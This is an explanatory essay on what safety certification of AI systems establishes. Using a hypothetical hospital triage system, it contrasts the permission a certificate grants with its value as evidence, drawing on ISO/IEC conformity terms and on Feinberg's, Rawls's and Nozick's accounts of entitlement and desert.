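# What Safety Certification of AI Systems Establishes: A Right to Deploy or Evidence of Trustworthiness

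## What a certificate says and what it permits

Safety certification of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a body's formal statement that the system, or the process or organisation behind it, meets stated safety criteria. Other industries have long relied on such statements. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) gives as examples the US EnergyStar programme for household appliances, the ISO 9001 certificate for quality management and the CE mark, which is compulsory for various products sold in the European Union. Certification came late to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, appeared only in December 2023.

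A certificate can serve as both permission and testimony. Where a law forbids anyone to sell or use a product without a certificate, obtaining one lifts the ban. Testimony, in the philosophers' sense, means learning something by taking another person's word for it. People who have not examined the product rely on the conclusion of someone who has.

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI system for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by how urgently they need care. The system would handle 100,000 patients a year. A certifier runs it on 1,000 randomly chosen past cases and issues a certificate if it makes no dangerous error, such as sending a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue. If the system passes, may the hospital use it, should the hospital believe it is safe, and are these the same question?

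### From a test to a licence

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose committees write standards jointly. A standard is a document that sets out requirements or guidance, and it is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a requirement as a need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. Both "no dangerous error on 1,000 cases" and "the system shall be safe" meet this definition, but the second leaves far more to the judgement of whoever does the checking.

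Conformity assessment is the procedure of checking a product against such requirements, whether by its maker or an outside body. In the triage case, somebody first draws the sample of 1,000 records. A laboratory then tests the system, which ISO/IEC define as determining one or more of its characteristics by a set procedure. Here the laboratory determines the number of dangerous errors and reports it to whoever ordered the test. An audit can cover more. The auditor gathers any relevant information, such as the developer's records of how it chose its training data, and judges how far the thing under audit meets requirements fixed beforehand. Next comes a review of whether the sample and tests were adequate, and then a decision on whether the evidence shows that the requirements are met. Attestation is the issue of a statement of that decision. Surveillance is the systematic repetition of these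 checks to keep the statement valid.

A certification decision leaves out some of the information in the test report. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national institute for measurement science, insist that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete. They give the example of a doctor, who cannot make an informed decision on a test result without knowing its margin of error. A laboratory can include such a margin in its report on the triage system, but the certification decision is a yes or a no, so a hospital that sees only the certificate does not learn how wide the margin was.

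The name of a statement of conformity depends on who makes it. When the developer of the triage system attests that its own product meets the requirements, ISO/IEC call the result a declaration. They reserve "certification" for a third party, a body that is independent of the developer and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls is not a third party. Neither is the hospital if it runs the tests itself, since it has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC put consumer groups and the regulators who protect consumers in the same class as the hospital, and they have no term for a statement of conformity from anyone in that class.

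Usage outside the standards bodies is looser. Cihon and colleagues use "self-certification" for cases where the applicant, who controls the product and wants the certificate, is also the certifier. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), until recently the field's world association, rejected the term in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), arguing that a certified quality management system needs a certificate from an independent, accredited body. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the applicant does have a conflict of interest. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge this and think audits and legal liability can sometimes reduce it.

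Certifiers can themselves be accredited. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a certification body, or another body that assesses conformity, is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. It covers how the certifier works and does not assess any particular product. In AI, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) has already accredited the certification body BSI to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the company as the first that UKAS accredited to do this. A companion standard for certifiers and the bodies that accredit them, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers matters such as auditors' competence in AI, how long an audit should take and how to suspend a certificate.

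Outside bodies certify companies against ISO's standards. ISO itself certifies nobody, so a company that claims to be "certified by ISO" is mistaken. Accreditation is optional for these certifiers. ISO advises buyers to check for it, but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. A certificate may therefore rest on several layers of outside checking or only on the judgment of the firm that issued it.

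Unlike a certificate, which records that something meets requirements, an authorisation or licence is a public authority's permission to do what would otherwise be forbidden. The authority grants it to the party that wants to act, such as the developer who wants to sell the triage system or the hospital that wants to run it. Electropedia's *approval* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines the closely related term "approval" as permission to market or use a product or process "for stated purposes or under stated conditions". An authority may make the certificate a condition of approval, in which case passing a single assessment yields both.

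### What can carry a certificate

"Certified AI" is ambiguous because certifiers can examine at least five things: a model, a system in a particular use, a management process, an organisation and a person.

A model is a mathematical object, produced from data by a learning algorithm, that turns inputs into predictions or text. The triage system includes the model, the software around it, the thresholds at which the system raises an alarm and the instructions that nurses follow when it does. Some proposals for regulation cover only the model. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, records strong support among some commenters for licensing high-risk foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other developers build. A certificate for such a model would cover hospitals, banks and schools at once, so it could not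 be specific about any of them.

Adel and colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory describe software that recognises ships in camera images. Images from the Antarctic and from warm seas differ in vessel types, light and quality, so a model trained on one set may fail on the other. Engineers call this domain shift. A triage model that does well on a city hospital's records could do poorly at a rural hospital for the same reason, where the patients are older and arrive later.

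In 2020, Malta's government launched a scheme designed to certify an AI system in a particular use, which tied the certificate closely to what the system would do. According to Cihon and colleagues, an applicant had to supply an account of how the system was built and maintained, a named administrator responsible for it, in most cases a software "harness" that takes over when a specified failure occurs, and a log of the system's activity on a machine in Malta. A public authority would review the application and an accredited auditor would confirm it. But nobody had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021, so their favourable view of the scheme rested on its design.

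Under ISO/IEC 42001, a certifier examines an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which it directs its work on AI. The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), requires the organisation to define which of its activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy, assess and treat the risks of its AI systems, assess their impact, audit itself, have its management review the results and correct what has gone wrong. The organisation sets its own AI objectives, consistent with its policy, and chooses its own methods for much of the rest, since the standard does not give specific guidance on management processes. The resulting evidence concerns the organisation's "responsibility and accountability regarding its role with respect to AI systems".

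So if the maker of the triage system holds this certificate, the hospital learns that the maker has a working procedure for finding and treating risks, but not how often the system misjudges a patient. The hospital also cannot assume that the certificate covers the team that built the product, because the certified "organisation" may be a single department of a larger firm, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The same FAQ notes that a new company may be able to obtain the certificate before it is fully in business, provided that its procedures are in place and it can show them. Certificate holders can describe the certificate accurately. In *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers that an independent party has confirmed that it is taking "proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities" in AI, which is a claim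 about the company's conduct and not a promise about any one product.

It is reasonable to treat a management certificate as some indirect evidence about what the managers produce. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, which found that certified firms had more environmental management practices in place and that those practices were associated with better environmental performance. These are correlations from another field, though, and firms that were already careful may simply have been the ones to apply.

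Organisations and individuals can also hold certificates. In 2018 Australia's Chief Scientist proposed a Turing Certification that would have covered both the developer company and its low-risk systems. Finland certifies introductory knowledge of AI, awarding a certificate to anyone who completes 90 per cent of the exercises in its free public course and scores at least half marks on those they attempt. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation suggested that both firms and individuals who audit AI systems could hold certificates of their expertise.

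A certificate for the maker and a certificate for the product cover different things, so some specialists want schemes that combine them. *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024), an announcement from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, describes a report in which an international working group recommended this. The institute helped convene the group. For the triage system, a joint certificate would cover the 1,000 test cases and the maker's procedure for handling complaints and updates, which matters because the product may change after the test.

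### Permission and testimony apart

Cihon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden quality to explain why a hospital would need testimony about a system it can watch at work. Outsiders can detect the first kind only through many observations or at great expense. A rate of rare dangerous errors is one example, since a single emergency department might wait months for the pattern to appear, and patients could be harmed in the meantime. Outsiders can't detect the second kind however long they watch. For instance, only someone with inside access can report whether the developer tested the system thoroughly before selling it. Certification passes this knowledge to people who lack it.

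A certificate can serve as testimony even where permission is not in question. Voluntary certificates are the clearest example. If no law restricts triage software, the hospital may use the system with or without a certificate, and the certificate is useful only for what the hospital can learn from it. NTIA likewise sees voluntary certification as a way to help buyers navigate the market, provided it is rigorous and independent. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary. The certification body DQS, which has a commercial interest in promoting the standard, acknowledges in *ISO 42001 Explained* that it "does not by itself confer compliance" with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, so a company can hold the certificate and still lack the right to put a particular system on the European market.

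An approval can also grant permission without providing evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose a town lets anyone who pays a twenty-pound fee run a market stall. The permit makes the trader's business lawful, but it shows customers only that the trader paid the fee, because nobody inspected the food. Approvals of AI systems could in principle work the same way, because Electropedia notes that an approval can rest on "completion of specified procedures" as well as on the fulfilment of requirements. If the procedure only requires the developer to file a form and wait thirty days, completing it doesn't show that the system is safe.

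Many schemes fall between the voluntary seal and the market permit. CDEI observes that regulation in aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices imposes hard requirements, and that certificates demonstrate compliance with them. NTIA describes mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. In such a scheme, the authority is supposed to allow a product onto the market because an examination has given it reason to think the product is safe.

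A certificate can serve as both evidence and permission, but the two have separate sources. ISO/IEC note in their definition of attestation that the assurance it conveys does not "of itself" provide contractual or other legal guarantees. Permission likewise has to come from outside the certificate, through a statute, a regulator's order or a clause in a purchase contract that makes the certificate a condition. The certificate's value as evidence comes from the examination. Suppose a law requires a hospital's triage system to be certified, and the system passes after handling 1,000 test cases without error. If parliament repeals the law a month later, the hospital no longer needs the certificate, but the 1,000 cases are as good evidence as before. If instead the law stands and, a week after the pass, nurses discover that the system has sent three patients with sepsis back to the waiting room,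 the hospital immediately has less reason to believe the system is safe. Its permission may well continue, though, until the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate.

Whether we may use a system is therefore a separate question from whether it is safe, much as philosophers distinguish being entitled to something under a rule from deserving it. A good scheme would make the answers agree as often as possible, and how often they agree depends on what the certifier checks. ISO/IEC's vocabulary distinguishes verification, which can confirm a claim about results already obtained, from validation, which can confirm that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The certifier in the triage case has verified that the system made no dangerous error on 1,000 past patients, but the hospital has to decide whether to use it for the 100,000 who will arrive next year.

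## The difference between being entitled to something and deserving it

Moral philosophers have a way to separate the hospital's question about permission from its question about safety. It comes mainly from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose essay "Justice and Personal Desert" appeared in 1963 and again in his 1970 book *Doing and Deserving*. "Desert" here means deserving something. Feinberg asked what people mean when they say someone deserves a prize, a grade or a punishment, and how this differs from saying the person has a right to it.

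### Feinberg's three conditions

Feinberg distinguishes three kinds of condition for treating someone a certain way. Eligibility conditions are minimum requirements, so failing one disqualifies a candidate, but meeting them all is not enough to secure the treatment. Qualification conditions are sufficient under the rules, so anyone who meets them is entitled to the treatment and can claim it as a right. Desert bases are the characteristics or past actions that make someone worthy of the treatment, and no regulation or procedure specifies them.

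Grant Babcock, a former philosophy editor at the website Libertarianism.org, explains the distinction with Feinberg's example of a US presidential election. To be eligible, a candidate must be a natural-born citizen aged 35 or over. To deserve the office, a candidate must be intelligent, honest and fair-minded, and have a programme that is good for the country and the tact and guile to carry it out. A majority of the electoral votes entitles a candidate to the office, and a dishonest candidate who wins one has as full a right to be president as an honest one.

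What makes someone deserve a treatment depends on the treatment. A fine singing voice may make someone deserve a music prize, but not a driving licence. Feinberg also notes that some treatments, such as praise and blame, come in opposed pairs, so a person can deserve good or ill. Prizes and grades are different, because people either deserve a given one or they don't. Certificates are like prizes in this respect, so a triage system that makes too many dangerous errors doesn't deserve a certificate, but it doesn't deserve punishment either.

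Babcock illustrates the conflict between entitlement and desert with a footrace. The runner who crosses the line first is entitled to the trophy, even if a faster runner lost only because of an injury halfway round. Both runners were eligible because they had entered and broken no rules. Crossing the line first was the qualification condition, and being the better runner was the desert basis. Usually the same person satisfies both, so a race is a sensible way to award a trophy for running, but here the injury kept the better runner from finishing first. On Feinberg's account, the officials are right to give the trophy to the slower runner, and a spectator who says the injured runner deserved it isn't contradicting them.

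Something close to this happened at the US Half Marathon Championships in Atlanta on 1 March 2026. According to Chavez (2026), in *Fixing The USATF Half Marathon Championships Controversy*, Jess McClain led the women's race by 50 metres at the 12-mile mark, before an official vehicle led her and the two runners behind her off the course. Molly Born, who had been more than a minute back, crossed the line first, and McClain came ninth. Born met the qualification condition by finishing first, but Sports Illustrated (2026) quotes her as saying she did "not feel like the winner".

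Feinberg holds that deserving something is always a reason to be given it, though not always a conclusive one. When desert conflicts with an entitlement, the entitlement usually prevails. The officials in Atlanta acted much as he would have expected. Michigan Public's *Runners misled at a qualifier race will still get invites* (2026) reports that they denied the misled runners' appeal, so Born kept her first place. But officials still gave weight to what McClain deserved. The Atlanta Track Club offered her $20,000, the same as the winner's prize, and Marathon Handbook reports that USA Track & Field, the sport's national governing body, named her co-champion. World Athletics, the international body, made a one-off exception to let the United States send seven women to the world championships instead of four, including McClain and the other two misled runners.

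The case doesn't match Babcock's footrace exactly, because an injury is bad luck, while a wrong turn behind an official car is the organisers' fault. McClain could say that the organisers owed her a properly marked course, which is a kind of entitlement. Still, the officials gave McClain new entitlements partly because she had been running better, and they did not take away Born's.

### Entitlement in Nozick and Rawls

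The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* treats entitlement as an empirical matter. You are entitled to some treatment if an institution in your society has a rule that grants it to anyone with a certain feature, and you have that feature. A customer with a written guarantee and a broken kettle is entitled to a refund, and anyone can confirm this by reading the guarantee and trying the kettle. Desert depends on what would be fitting, so reading the rules can't settle it. In the entry's example, a grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild who never respected him, and nothing to a poor and kind one. The rich grandchild is legally entitled to the money, but the kind one may deserve some of it.

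Robert Nozick, a libertarian political philosopher, took the distinction from Feinberg and based a theory of property on entitlement. Babcock traces the borrowing to an endnote in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), attached to an example of a restaurant that serves better food than its rivals, charges less and works hard to do so. Perhaps the restaurant deserves your business, but it isn't entitled to it, and you don't wrong it by eating elsewhere. Similarly, a developer whose triage system is the safest on the market has no right to a hospital's business.

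Nozick then uses entitlement to defend unequal wealth. A critic may object that nobody deserves the talents they were born with, so nobody deserves the money those talents bring in. Nozick replies that people can be entitled to their talents without deserving them, and that they are also entitled to what they gain from those talents through legitimate processes, such as voluntary exchange. His notion of entitlement is wider than the encyclopedia's, since he thinks some entitlements, such as a person's claim to their own body, don't depend on any institution. A developer's right to sell certified triage software is an entitlement of the narrower kind, which exists only because a legislature or regulator created it.

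John Rawls, Nozick's opponent, gives a better account of why such rule-made entitlements matter. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) describes society as a cooperative venture under public rules. People decide what to do partly by considering what the rules would entitle them to, and once they have done it, they have a legitimate expectation that others will honor those entitlements. Suppose a developer spends two years building a product to meet the published test for triage systems, and the product passes. If the regulator then withholds the certificate because it has privately come to prefer another test, the developer has a serious complaint. The complaint rests on the published rule and the developer's reliance on it, so it would be just as strong if the product were mediocre.

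Rawls denies that a just society should aim to give people what they morally deserve. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Legitimate expectations*, call this one of the most radical features of his theory because it breaks with a tradition that runs back to Leibniz. They quote him as saying that his principles of justice "do not mention moral desert". Nozick disagrees with Rawls about almost everything else in how wealth should be distributed, but he doesn't base distribution on desert either.

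### Whether desert comes before the rules

Philosophers also dispute whether institutional rules create desert or whether it is pre-institutional, meaning that it exists independently of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the pre-institutional view with the case of an athlete who trains for years, at great sacrifice, for a competition that the organisers cancel at the last minute. No rule gives hard-working athletes a right to compete, so she was not entitled to, yet many people would say she deserved the chance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of the last person on Earth, who builds a shelter and grows crops. She seems to deserve the benefit of her work, although no institutions are left.

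Institutionalists point out that many of the things people deserve make no sense without rules. For example, nobody can deserve first place in a car race if there are no car races. Their opponents reply that the institution only determines what a driver deserves, such as a certain kind of trophy. They hold that the driver deserves something because of effort and performance, which would merit some response under any rules or none.

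The distinction between entitlement and desert matters because people use desert to criticise institutions. If deserving a grade just means having met the rules for getting it, nobody can object that the rules give good grades to undeserving students. *Brute Luck Equality and Desert* makes a related point that if what people deserve is simply what they are owed as a matter of justice, then desert is a conclusion about what is just and can't be one of the premises. Samuel Scheffler, whose reading the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, disagrees with readers who attribute a purely institutional view of desert to Rawls. He thinks Rawls derives desert from principles of justice that are independent of any particular institution and can be used to judge it.

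David Cummiskey takes an intermediate position, tying desert to the purpose of an institution instead of its rules. In his example of a race, if the purpose of racing is to honour skill, the most skilful runner deserves to win, even when the rules give the prize to someone else.

We can apply the distinction to certification without settling this dispute. On the pre-institutional view, a triage system is fit to rely on because of how it sorts patients, whether or not anyone has devised a test. On Cummiskey's view, the purpose of a safety test is to pick out safe systems, so an unsafe system that passes by luck has its certificate without deserving it. An undeserving certified system is impossible only on the crudest institutional view, which equates deserving a certificate with satisfying the rule. That view awkwardly implies that if a regulator decided to certify every system whose developer's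 name begins with A, all those systems would deserve their certificates.

### Cakes, trials and bets

Rawls's classification of procedures helps explain why passing a safety test doesn't settle whether a system is safe. He classifies procedures by whether there is a standard for the right outcome independent of the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to produce that outcome.

Rawls illustrates perfect procedural justice with several people dividing a cake, assuming that equal shares are fair. If one person cuts the cake and takes the last piece, that person will cut equal slices to avoid being left with the smallest. We know which division is fair before the procedure begins, and the procedure guarantees it, provided that the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. Rawls thinks such procedures are rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

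Rawls uses a criminal trial as his example of imperfect procedural justice. The right outcome is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offence. The verdict can't change whether they did, and nobody knows how to design a trial that always finds out. A court may follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Rawls calls this a miscarriage of justice and stresses that it need not be anyone's fault.

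Gambling is an example of pure procedural justice. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, because there is no independent standard for how much each player should end up with. Rawls adds that the players must actually make the bets. You aren't entitled to your neighbour's money just because you might have won it.

A safety test, like a criminal trial, can be carried out correctly and still reach the wrong result. Suppose the hospital and the regulator agree that a trustworthy triage system makes a dangerous error on at most one patient in 10,000. The certifier wants to know whether a candidate's true error rate among the patients it will meet is within that limit. It tests each candidate on 1,000 randomly drawn cases and passes those that make no dangerous errors. If errors are independent of one another, a system that errs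 on one patient in 1,000, ten times the limit, has a 0.999^1000 chance of passing, or about 37 per cent. A system that errs on exactly one patient in 10,000 meets the standard but has an almost 10 per cent chance of failing. Over a year with 100,000 patients, the first system would make about 100 dangerous errors and the second about 10.

Once the parties have fixed the limit, there is an independent right answer about whether the system meets it, even though people chose the figure of one in 10,000 and could have chosen another. Similarly, a legislature decides what counts as theft, but once it has decided, whether the defendant took the money doesn't depend on what the jury concludes.

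Suppose a city will let ten companies test delivery robots on its pavements, and forty companies with equally suitable robots apply. The city draws lots. If the draw was honest, the thirty losers can't complain that it picked the wrong ten, because there was no right ten to pick. But it would be absurd for the city to draw lots to find out which robots stop when a child runs in front of them, because that is already settled before the draw, and the draw would reveal nothing about it.

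The permission that comes with a certificate is like winnings from a bet in one respect. A developer who never submitted a system that would have passed has no certificate and no right to one, just as a gambler who stayed at home has no winnings. Safety is different, because an untested system can still be safe. This is also why Rawls's treatment of income doesn't carry over to safety tests. He thinks that, within limits, any distribution that results from just institutions is itself just, so there is no further question of whether each person got the right amount. When a triage system passes a safety test, there is still the question of whether it is safe, and the answer matters to patients.

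Compliance with some requirements can be checked almost perfectly. If a system must make no dangerous errors on a specified set of 1,000 cases, running it on those cases and checking its answers will establish whether it complied. How the system will do with next year's patients is still uncertain.

### The triage system in four cases

Under Feinberg's eligibility condition, the developer of the triage system might have to submit a finished version, state its purpose and pay a fee. The qualification condition is that the system makes no dangerous error on the 1,000 cases. The desert basis is that it seldom makes a dangerous error on the patients who will arrive, when nurses use it as they would on a busy night.

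In the footrace, the runner who crosses the line also receives the trophy, but here the system passes the test and the developer or the hospital receives the permission, since software has no use for a legal right. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can strictly deserve anything, but here "the system deserves its certificate" need only mean that relying on it for triage is warranted.

A system may or may not be certified, and it may or may not be trustworthy, which gives four cases. Suppose developers submit 100 triage systems under a law that forbids hospitals to use uncertified ones. Eighty are trustworthy and make a dangerous error on one patient in 10,000. The other twenty are untrustworthy and make a dangerous error on one patient in 1,000. The last column of the table gives the expected number of systems in each case, using the chances of passing calculated above.

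| Case | May a hospital use it? | Is relying on it warranted? | Expected number out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified and trustworthy | Yes | Yes | 72 |
| Certified but not trustworthy (false pass) | Yes | No | 7 |
| Refused though trustworthy (false refusal) | No | Yes | 8 |
| Refused and not trustworthy | No | No | 13 |

These proportions are invented, and a different mix of systems or a different test would change them. Here, entitlement and desert match for 85 of the 100 systems and differ for the other 15. The seven systems with a false pass resemble the slower runner who wins because a rival is injured. Their developers have met the published condition and can legitimately expect to be allowed to sell them. The eight with a false refusal resemble the injured runner. Their developers may feel unfairly treated, but patients may lose more if the hospital keeps using a less accurate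 method of sorting them.

Certificates let a hospital tell the 79 systems in the table that passed from the 21 that failed, but not the seven false passes from the 72 sound ones. False passes are also more likely to be discovered than wrongful refusals. Once a hospital starts using a falsely certified system, nurses may notice patients coming to harm. If the regulator wrongly refuses a system, no hospital uses it, and nobody observes the harm it would have prevented.

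The table leaves out systems that nobody submits. A university team might build an excellent triage system but be unable to afford the fee. Like the athlete whose competition was cancelled, the system has the quality the test is meant to find but no chance to show it. Its lack of a certificate is then no evidence against it, though a refusal would have been some evidence.

### Whether a good rule makes desert redundant

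A sceptic could accept the four cases and conclude only that the test is poor. Suppose the regulator improves it until nearly every trustworthy system passes and nearly every other system fails. The conflicting cases almost disappear, and the hospital need only check whether a system is certified. Asking whether the system also deserves its certificate then seems pointless. It may even be dangerous, because an official who can reject a system that has passed by calling it undeserving can use the same power to protect a friend's company from competition.

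Ordinary usage gives the sceptic some support. *The Complete Idea of Justice* observes that when a person both deserves something and is entitled to it, either word will do, and that people tend to notice the difference only when the two plainly conflict. If good rules prevented these conflicts, perhaps people could forget the difference.

But to improve the test, the regulator might first try a larger sample, say 30,000 cases, while still allowing no dangerous errors. That would stop virtually all of the untrustworthy systems, but it would also fail about 95 per cent of the trustworthy ones, because a system that errs on one patient in 10,000 will probably err at least once in 30,000. A better test uses 100,000 cases and allows up to 30 dangerous errors. A trustworthy system will make about 10 and an untrustworthy one about 100, so the test will very rarely misjudge either kind. To see that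 this is the best of the three tests, the regulator has to compare each test's results with the systems' real error rates. It couldn't learn this from the rule alone, since every system that passes a test has, by definition, met that test's conditions. The sceptic who calls a rule "well-designed" is therefore already relying on a standard outside the rule.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general form of this argument, in which rejecting pre-institutional desert leaves no concept of desert outside an institution by which to judge that institution. The sceptic can fairly reply that the outside standard in the triage case is patient safety, which the regulator can appeal to without using the word "deserve". Rawls, as Scheffler reads him, likewise judges institutions by principles of justice that don't depend on desert. This reply seems right, and anyone who dislikes the word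 "desert" can say "trustworthy" instead without changing anything in the table. But the sceptic can't drop the second question and keep only the first, because then there would be no way to tell a good test from a bad one.

The sceptic has a stronger case about the inspector who applies the rule. Developers need to know in advance what will count, and they are entitled to the same treatment as their competitors. An inspector who runs the published test and then decides by a personal sense of merit gives them neither. In ordinary cases, the inspector should apply the test as written, and anyone who doubts that it picks out the right systems should raise this with whoever has the authority to revise it.

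Messina (2016), in *Desert in liberal justice*, offers a way to think about buyers, who are in a different position from inspectors. He argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a theory of justice can take desert seriously even if its institutions don't try to guarantee that people get what they deserve. The institutions must leave individuals free to treat one another as they deserve, and the theory must also call for a "desert ethos", a set of principles that guides how citizens treat each other without being part of the coercive structure. Messina is writing about justice between people, so his view applies to software only by analogy. A law that permits hospitals to use any certified triage system leaves them free to compare the certified ones, ask for error rates and buy the safest. If the law instead required every hospital to buy the cheapest certified system, hospitals would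 lose that choice, and patients would depend on how good the certification test was.

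## Whether an AI system can deserve to be trusted

When the triage system passes its test, the developer or the hospital receives permission to deploy it, but the quality that the certifier tested for belongs to the software.

The permission and the quality can also change independently later. If the developer sells the software, the new owner may have to apply for permission again, even though the rate of dangerous errors is the same. If the developer updates the software, the permission may stay in place while the error rate changes.

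It is unclear what it means to say that an AI system deserves to be deployed. It could mean that the software deserves it much as a hard worker deserves a raise, that deployment is a fitting response to the software's qualities, or that the developer took enough care to deserve the chance to sell it.

### Films, mountains and software

Philosophers disagree about what kinds of thing can deserve anything, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert describes the view that only humans can deserve things as conservative. If some self-awareness is enough, chimpanzees and bottlenose dolphins qualify too. Saul Smilansky argues that all desert requires responsibility of some kind. Triage software does not meet that condition, because it did not choose its training data or decide to work hard.

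Fred Feldman denies that deserving something always requires being responsible for it. Philosophers who agree with him can argue that a tornado victim may deserve financial help although nobody caused the storm. But this example gives little support to the idea that software can deserve trust. The victim deserves help because of a loss, and triage software loses nothing when a hospital switches it off. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* treats desert as a kind of fittingness and also relates it to well-being, but there is no reason to think that triage software has any well-being.

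In ordinary speech, people use "deserve" more broadly. They say that *Gone with the Wind* deserves its reputation as a great film and that K2 deserves its reputation as one of the hardest mountains to climb, even though a mountain isn't responsible for its difficulty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers accept a broad notion of desert that could cover such cases, while others think these statements are only a loose way of saying how people should judge the film or the mountain. "Merit" is a more careful word here, because many philosophers apply it more widely. A man can merit admiration for good looks he was born with, and objects can have merit too. In this sense, the triage system merits its certificate if it really does make few dangerous errors.

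The claim that an AI system deserves its certificate is easier to defend than the claim that it deserves to be deployed. K2 deserves its reputation because the reputation is accurate, but it doesn't follow that anyone should climb it. Likewise, a certificate may accurately credit the triage system with a low error rate while the hospital has good reason not to use the system, for example because its nurses already sort patients better.

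Another difficulty is that most theorists, including Feinberg, think desert depends only on past and present facts, while the triage system's desert basis is its performance on future patients. Feldman and David Schmidtz allow some desert to rest on future performance. Their critics reply that something that hasn't happened can't make anyone deserving now. We can avoid this dispute by treating the basis as a present disposition. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and a triage system can already be disposed to make few dangerous errors on the patients the hospital expects.

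The reading based on the developer's care can account for responsibility, since developers are people or companies of people, but it has difficulty dividing credit. Michael Boylan imagines one man who receives a puzzle that is 80 per cent complete and finishes it, and another who starts from nothing and completes 80 per cent but doesn't finish. Many people would credit the first man with completing the puzzle, though he did a quarter as much work. A company that builds a triage product on another company's foundation model is in a similar position to the first man.

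Patients have little reason to mind how that credit is divided. A careful developer can be unlucky and produce a system that errs ten times too often, and a careless one can produce a good system. The developer's care is still evidence of the software's quality, especially in situations the test cases didn't cover, but it can't replace that quality.

### Relying on something and trusting it

The word "trustworthy" raises a similar problem, because people can rely on someone without trusting them. Since Annette Baier used the example in 1986, philosophers have illustrated this with the people of Königsberg, who supposedly relied on Immanuel Kant to take his daily walk at the same hour. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, explains that most philosophical theories define trust as reliance plus something that only an agent can supply. Baier and Karen Jones add optimism about the other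 person's goodwill, while Katherine Hawley adds the belief that the other person has a commitment and will meet it.

If trustworthiness requires goodwill, triage software can be reliable but never trustworthy. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think a theory with this requirement is too centred on humans. We can ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and answer yes or no, without first finding out whether it has a will.

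Hawley's theory looks easier to extend to AI because it doesn't depend on motives. On this theory, a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments by taking them on cautiously and meeting them diligently. Software doesn't literally commit to anything, but perhaps its design can take the place of commitments, so that a cancer detector's commitments are whatever its designers meant it to do. Simion and Kelp object that a detector's design could leave it unable to recognise the simplest and most common tumours. Such a detector would do everything its design requires, so it would count as no less trustworthy than one that finds them.

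For people, Hawley answers that anyone who takes on a role also commits to taking on the further commitments that go with it. A doctor still has the duties of the job even if she never promised to perform them. Perhaps any cancer detector is likewise committed to finding common tumours. Simion and Kelp reply that a particular product has a design plan, but the general kind "cancer detector" has none, so the extra commitment has no source. They add that a self-driving car that never committed to taking anyone anywhere would leave no commitment unfulfilled, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

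These objections are much weaker if we look at the developer's commitments instead of the software's. A company that sells a cancer detector has led customers to believe that the product detects cancer, whatever the design plan says. If the company also publishes a maximum error rate, customers can check whether it meets that commitment. A developer could still avoid breaking its commitments by promising very little, but a certification scheme can prevent this by requiring every applicant to commit to the same limit.

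### Trustworthiness as doing one's job

In Simion and Kelp's own theory, a trustworthy thing is disposed to fulfil its obligations. An artefact's obligations come from its functions, so software can have obligations without having a conscience. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood, so there is a way it should work, and the same is true of a washing machine.

Some functions come from the designer's intentions. Others, which philosophers call etiological functions, come from history. People keep making knives because earlier knives cut things, so a knife should cut, even if its maker intended something else. When the two kinds of function conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. Hospitals keep using cancer detectors because earlier ones found tumours, so Simion and Kelp count the faulty detector, which misses common tumours, as malfunctioning even though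 it works exactly as designed.

Trustworthiness comes in degrees. A system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its function-based obligations to do that task. We call a system "trustworthy" without qualification when it comes close enough to this ideal on the relevant tasks, and the context determines which tasks are relevant and how close is enough. Patients discussing the triage system probably have heart attacks and sepsis in mind, while the hospital's finance director may be thinking about queue length. They could disagree about whether the system is trustworthy even if they agree about everything it does.

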